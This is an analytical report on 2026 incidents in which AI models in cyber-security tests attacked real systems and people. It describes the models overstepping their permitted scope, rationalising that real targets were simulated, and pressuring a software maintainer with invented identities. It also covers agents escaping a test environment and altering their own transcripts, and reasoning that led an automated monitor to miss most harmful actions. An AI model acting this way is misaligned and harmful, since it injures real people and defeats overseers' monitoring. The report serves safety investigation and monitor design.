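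The evidence that the models believed this was mostly what they had written, and some of that already fit poorly with the belief. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then rejected the possibility that the internet it was using was real. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the 2026 date as proof of a staged environment.

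By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was describing motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems in the incidents. Anthropic withdrew the July claim in its full assessment, published on 9 September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been reckless about possible harm.

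This matters to an overseer because it determines whether a tool could find a mismatch between Mythos 5's activations and its words. There would be a mismatch if the model understood its surroundings correctly and wrote something else, but not if it was simply wrong about them.

### Signs that Mythos 5 could recognise but did not

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real network. They showed the tool outputs from the incident (the responses the model had received from programs and websites) one at a time to separate copies of it. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly identified only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and took no position on the other 27%.

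The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was only commenting as it worked. That difference explains little of the gap, since "real" judgements are still under 2% when outputs without a position are excluded. A better excuse for the original model is that it had read an instruction saying there was no internet, which gave it reason to lean towards a simulation. The copies had not read that instruction.

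How well the instruction excuses the model's mistake depends on how much contrary evidence the model saw. Suppose the instruction justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of a real network was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds of a real network by 128, making it more likely than a simulation. The signs in the incident weren't independent, because a simulation good enough to imitate one website could imitate others. But the run continued for about 1,850 actions after the model first reached the internet, so while the instruction is a reasonable explanation for the initial mistake, it is a poor explanation for why the model never tested whether the network was real.

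The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. An overseer who relied on asking would therefore have been most likely to get a denial just as the harm was about to happen. The figure later rose to about 40% after a compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier text of a long task.

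Other answers depended on the apparent audience. When the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. After the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. These answers can't all be honest reports of one belief. However, Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it warns that small changes in a question's wording changed the answers.

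### Changing what the model wrote without changing what it did

If the false belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. The researchers tested this by editing the transcript and letting the model continue. When they strengthened the signs of a real network at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way.

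Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet had much more effect. The model then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated place to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it.

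Even a perfect readout of whether Mythos 5 thought the network was real would therefore have predicted its next action poorly. In five places, it responded to signs of a real network by setting the question aside and noting that its next step would work either way, although none of those steps was itself harmful.

### What the internal readouts added

Anthropic used two of the tools described earlier. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes descriptions of activations, and the template lens scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

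The template lens gave words of doubt slightly higher scores where the model described its environment as a simulation (the 11.6% against 8.2% given earlier), though it had written nothing hesitant there. This is weak evidence that the model doubted its description, and such doubt would still fall far short of believing that the environment was real.

The NLA result is more direct. The model explicitly called the environment a simulation in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the NLA descriptions contained a signal that it was real. The researchers counted a signal only if the surrounding text did not use the word "real" or question the simulation, so the NLA could not have copied the idea from there. In one case, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real checkout page that had loaded.

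But "real" can also just mean "working". A person in a sealed exercise might say that a real checkout page had loaded, rather than an error message. NLAs also invent details, and as with the signs of evaluation awareness, rare errors add up over many tokens. If the researchers had read 100 descriptions per action, and 1 in 500 contained a stray "real", about 18% of actions would have carried a false signal. Repeating the count on a run in a network that truly was a simulation would show how much of the 19% to discount.

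The researchers also applied the NLA to answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as a simulation. They found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). A sign counted as stable if at least three of five sampled readings showed it on ten or more tokens. Some descriptions included "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these descriptions may simply summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and would probably have continued afterwards. Requiring the sign to recur removes many random inventions, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because an accurate summary would recur too.

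Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right. Although all three results support the same conclusion, two come from one tool, and the researchers could not rule out an ordinary explanation for any of them.

### Wrong about the network, or wrong about permission

When its target disappeared, the research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. Some of the evidence was odd, such as implausibly fast replies, but separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real network, compared with 31% in the original model's reasoning. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

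The model did stop when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic found this encouraging in July. But it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the September reruns, which suggests that the earlier stop was luck. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time. It also always gave up soon after losing its target when new instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty.

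The readouts mostly matched what this model had written. The researchers found signs of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real, but no other evidence of unspoken doubts in the original run. This suggests that NLA readouts do not show hidden recognition every time a model writes about simulations, which is a rough check on the Mythos 5 result. It is only rough because the two models need separate NLAs and wrote very different transcripts.

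In follow-up answers about what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real, this model indicated in 225 of 300 that it would not proceed. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was not real. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in a comparison group of answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. We can learn little from this comparison, because answers that end in stopping contain no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely summarised the text would produce the same difference.

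Opus 4.7's reasoning correctly described a real website with real users, and it said the company was real in 89% of follow-up answers. But it wrongly said in 75% of answers that it was authorised, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

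Reruns confirmed that the misunderstanding that mattered was about permission. The unmodified model acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The early version of Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.7 more than the other two. It never mentioned a simulation in its reasoning, but it treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and never asked whether it had permission.

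| Model | What it wrote about the systems | What it got wrong | What stopped it in reruns | What internal readouts added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Whether they were real | An outright statement that the target was on the public internet, at least by the original route | Weak signs of unspoken doubt and rationalisation |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Whether they were real, after testing it | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Signs of rationalisation, but no sign of hidden doubt |
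| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Whether it had permission | A note that access was prohibited | No readings reported |

Even a perfect probe for distinguishing "real" from "simulated" would have missed the Opus 4.7 attack, because it would have correctly shown that the model took the company to be real. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to think of permission beforehand or notice that open-ended descriptions didn't mention it.

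### Reasoning that persuaded the monitor

Anthropic's investigators trusted the models' written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the readouts or the edited reruns because, they said, researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. That is a fair reason to be cautious about new tools, but familiar evidence can still be inaccurate, and the July report went wrong by relying on the written reasoning.

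An automatic monitor had the same weakness. Anthropic ran the transcripts through one of its offline monitors, in which another Claude model checks an agent's actions for sabotage or unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning in the transcripts led it to classify the environment as a simulation and the activity as therefore permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%.

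Hiding the reasoning is not a general remedy. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it, and it flagged none of the tool calls or results. For Anthropic's other safeguards, the share of actions flagged or blocked also varied a lot between the incidents:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
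| Offline monitor with the reasoning | About 1% | Caught, but only through what the model wrote about harm | About 50% during the attack |
| Offline monitor without the reasoning | About 50% | Nothing to flag | Not reported |
| Check on each action in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Classifiers for hacking, applied to actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The hacking classifiers' results are less impressive than they look, because many of the flags came before the models had reached the internet. The classifiers detect hacking, which the exercise asked for, so they cannot distinguish an attack on the fictional target from an attack on a real company. Anthropic therefore does not use them in such tests. It reports that new monitors, built to block escapes from test environments as they happen, reliably catch these behaviours.

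The researchers applied the NLA and the template lens only afterwards, to transcripts they already knew contained an attack, so the results do not show whether an overseer using either tool during the run would have stopped anything. One reason to doubt it is the number of false alarms. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review contained one of the first three incidents, so a readout that wrongly flagged just 1% of the other runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms for at most six true ones. Another reason is that using an NLA to describe every token of the research model's 50,000-token deliberation would take about 25 million tokens.

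The overseers also wrongly believed that the network was sealed, which would have been a further obstacle. They would have agreed with a description that the model took the network for a simulation, and they could easily have dismissed any mention of a real network as one of the NLA's inventions. The readout could have helped only if it had led someone to check the connection.

### A second case, with internet access allowed

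In the same month, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its normal practice, and this time nobody had told the model that it had no internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with that model. In the most serious one, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was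 acting in the real world, a more cautious position than Anthropic had taken in July.

The agent also misread only part of its situation. iTnews, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real", yet the agent treated the developers there as part of the exercise. Anthropic later found the same pattern in simulated versions of such tests. In about a quarter of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it described the infrastructure as real but the people on it as bots or actors. A readout correctly showing that the model considered the internet real would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

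*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own investigation into the causes. The investigators edited the summary of earlier work that the model received partway through its task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses, or asked it about the maintainer.

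After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person.

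So a correct answer to a direct question is poor evidence that a model will act on that answer. This is a problem for investigators who rank follow-up answers among their most trusted evidence. The result also fits Anthropic's finding that a reminder became much less effective within three turns, because AISI put its additions in a summary that the model read before up to 50 turns of further work.

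Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the behaviour as motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, such as taking the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not a real person, and Mythos 5 used such arguments more than the other models, including less capable ones from Anthropic. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a true conclusion is easier to support with valid arguments. Repeating the test with an invented maintainer would show whether the task leads models to argue badly that the maintainer is not real, or whether they argue badly for whichever answer is wrong.

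These reruns are also harder to interpret because a model that took its surroundings for a simulation was now right. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, OpenAI's newer models tried to deliver malicious code more often than its older ones, from 0% of runs for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's newer models tried much less often than its older ones, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise a test of their alignment, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. An internal readout might help separate real improvement from test recognition, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the investigators worked mainly from written reasoning and answers. They say they could not verify either source, but that they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning.

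### Investigations without internal access

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in September to investigate the Claude incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. It had already examined the July breach at OpenAI, in which agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report on that breach never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

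The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a practical reason to record something the agents do not write themselves. Henry, who builds probes, has an interest in this conclusion but acknowledges not having shown that probes still work against agents that know about them. The case also supports using simpler tools. OpenAI says that the monitor of written reasoning it now uses, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

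In the priorities update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now devotes more effort to monitoring misbehaviour that models do not put into words and to tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigations such as those of the two Mythos 5 incidents often depend on understanding what a model was "thinking" when it acted. To support the expectation that written reasoning will become less informative, the update cites Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

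That is a good reason to develop internal monitoring before it becomes indispensable, but it concerns reasoning that is missing from the text. Mythos 5 wrote out a great deal of its reasoning, and the monitor accepted it. Anthropic already has a simple method that worked on the same transcript, which is to hide the reasoning from the monitor. To improve on that, an internal readout would have to catch more than this monitor does without raising more false alarms on exercises that really are sealed.
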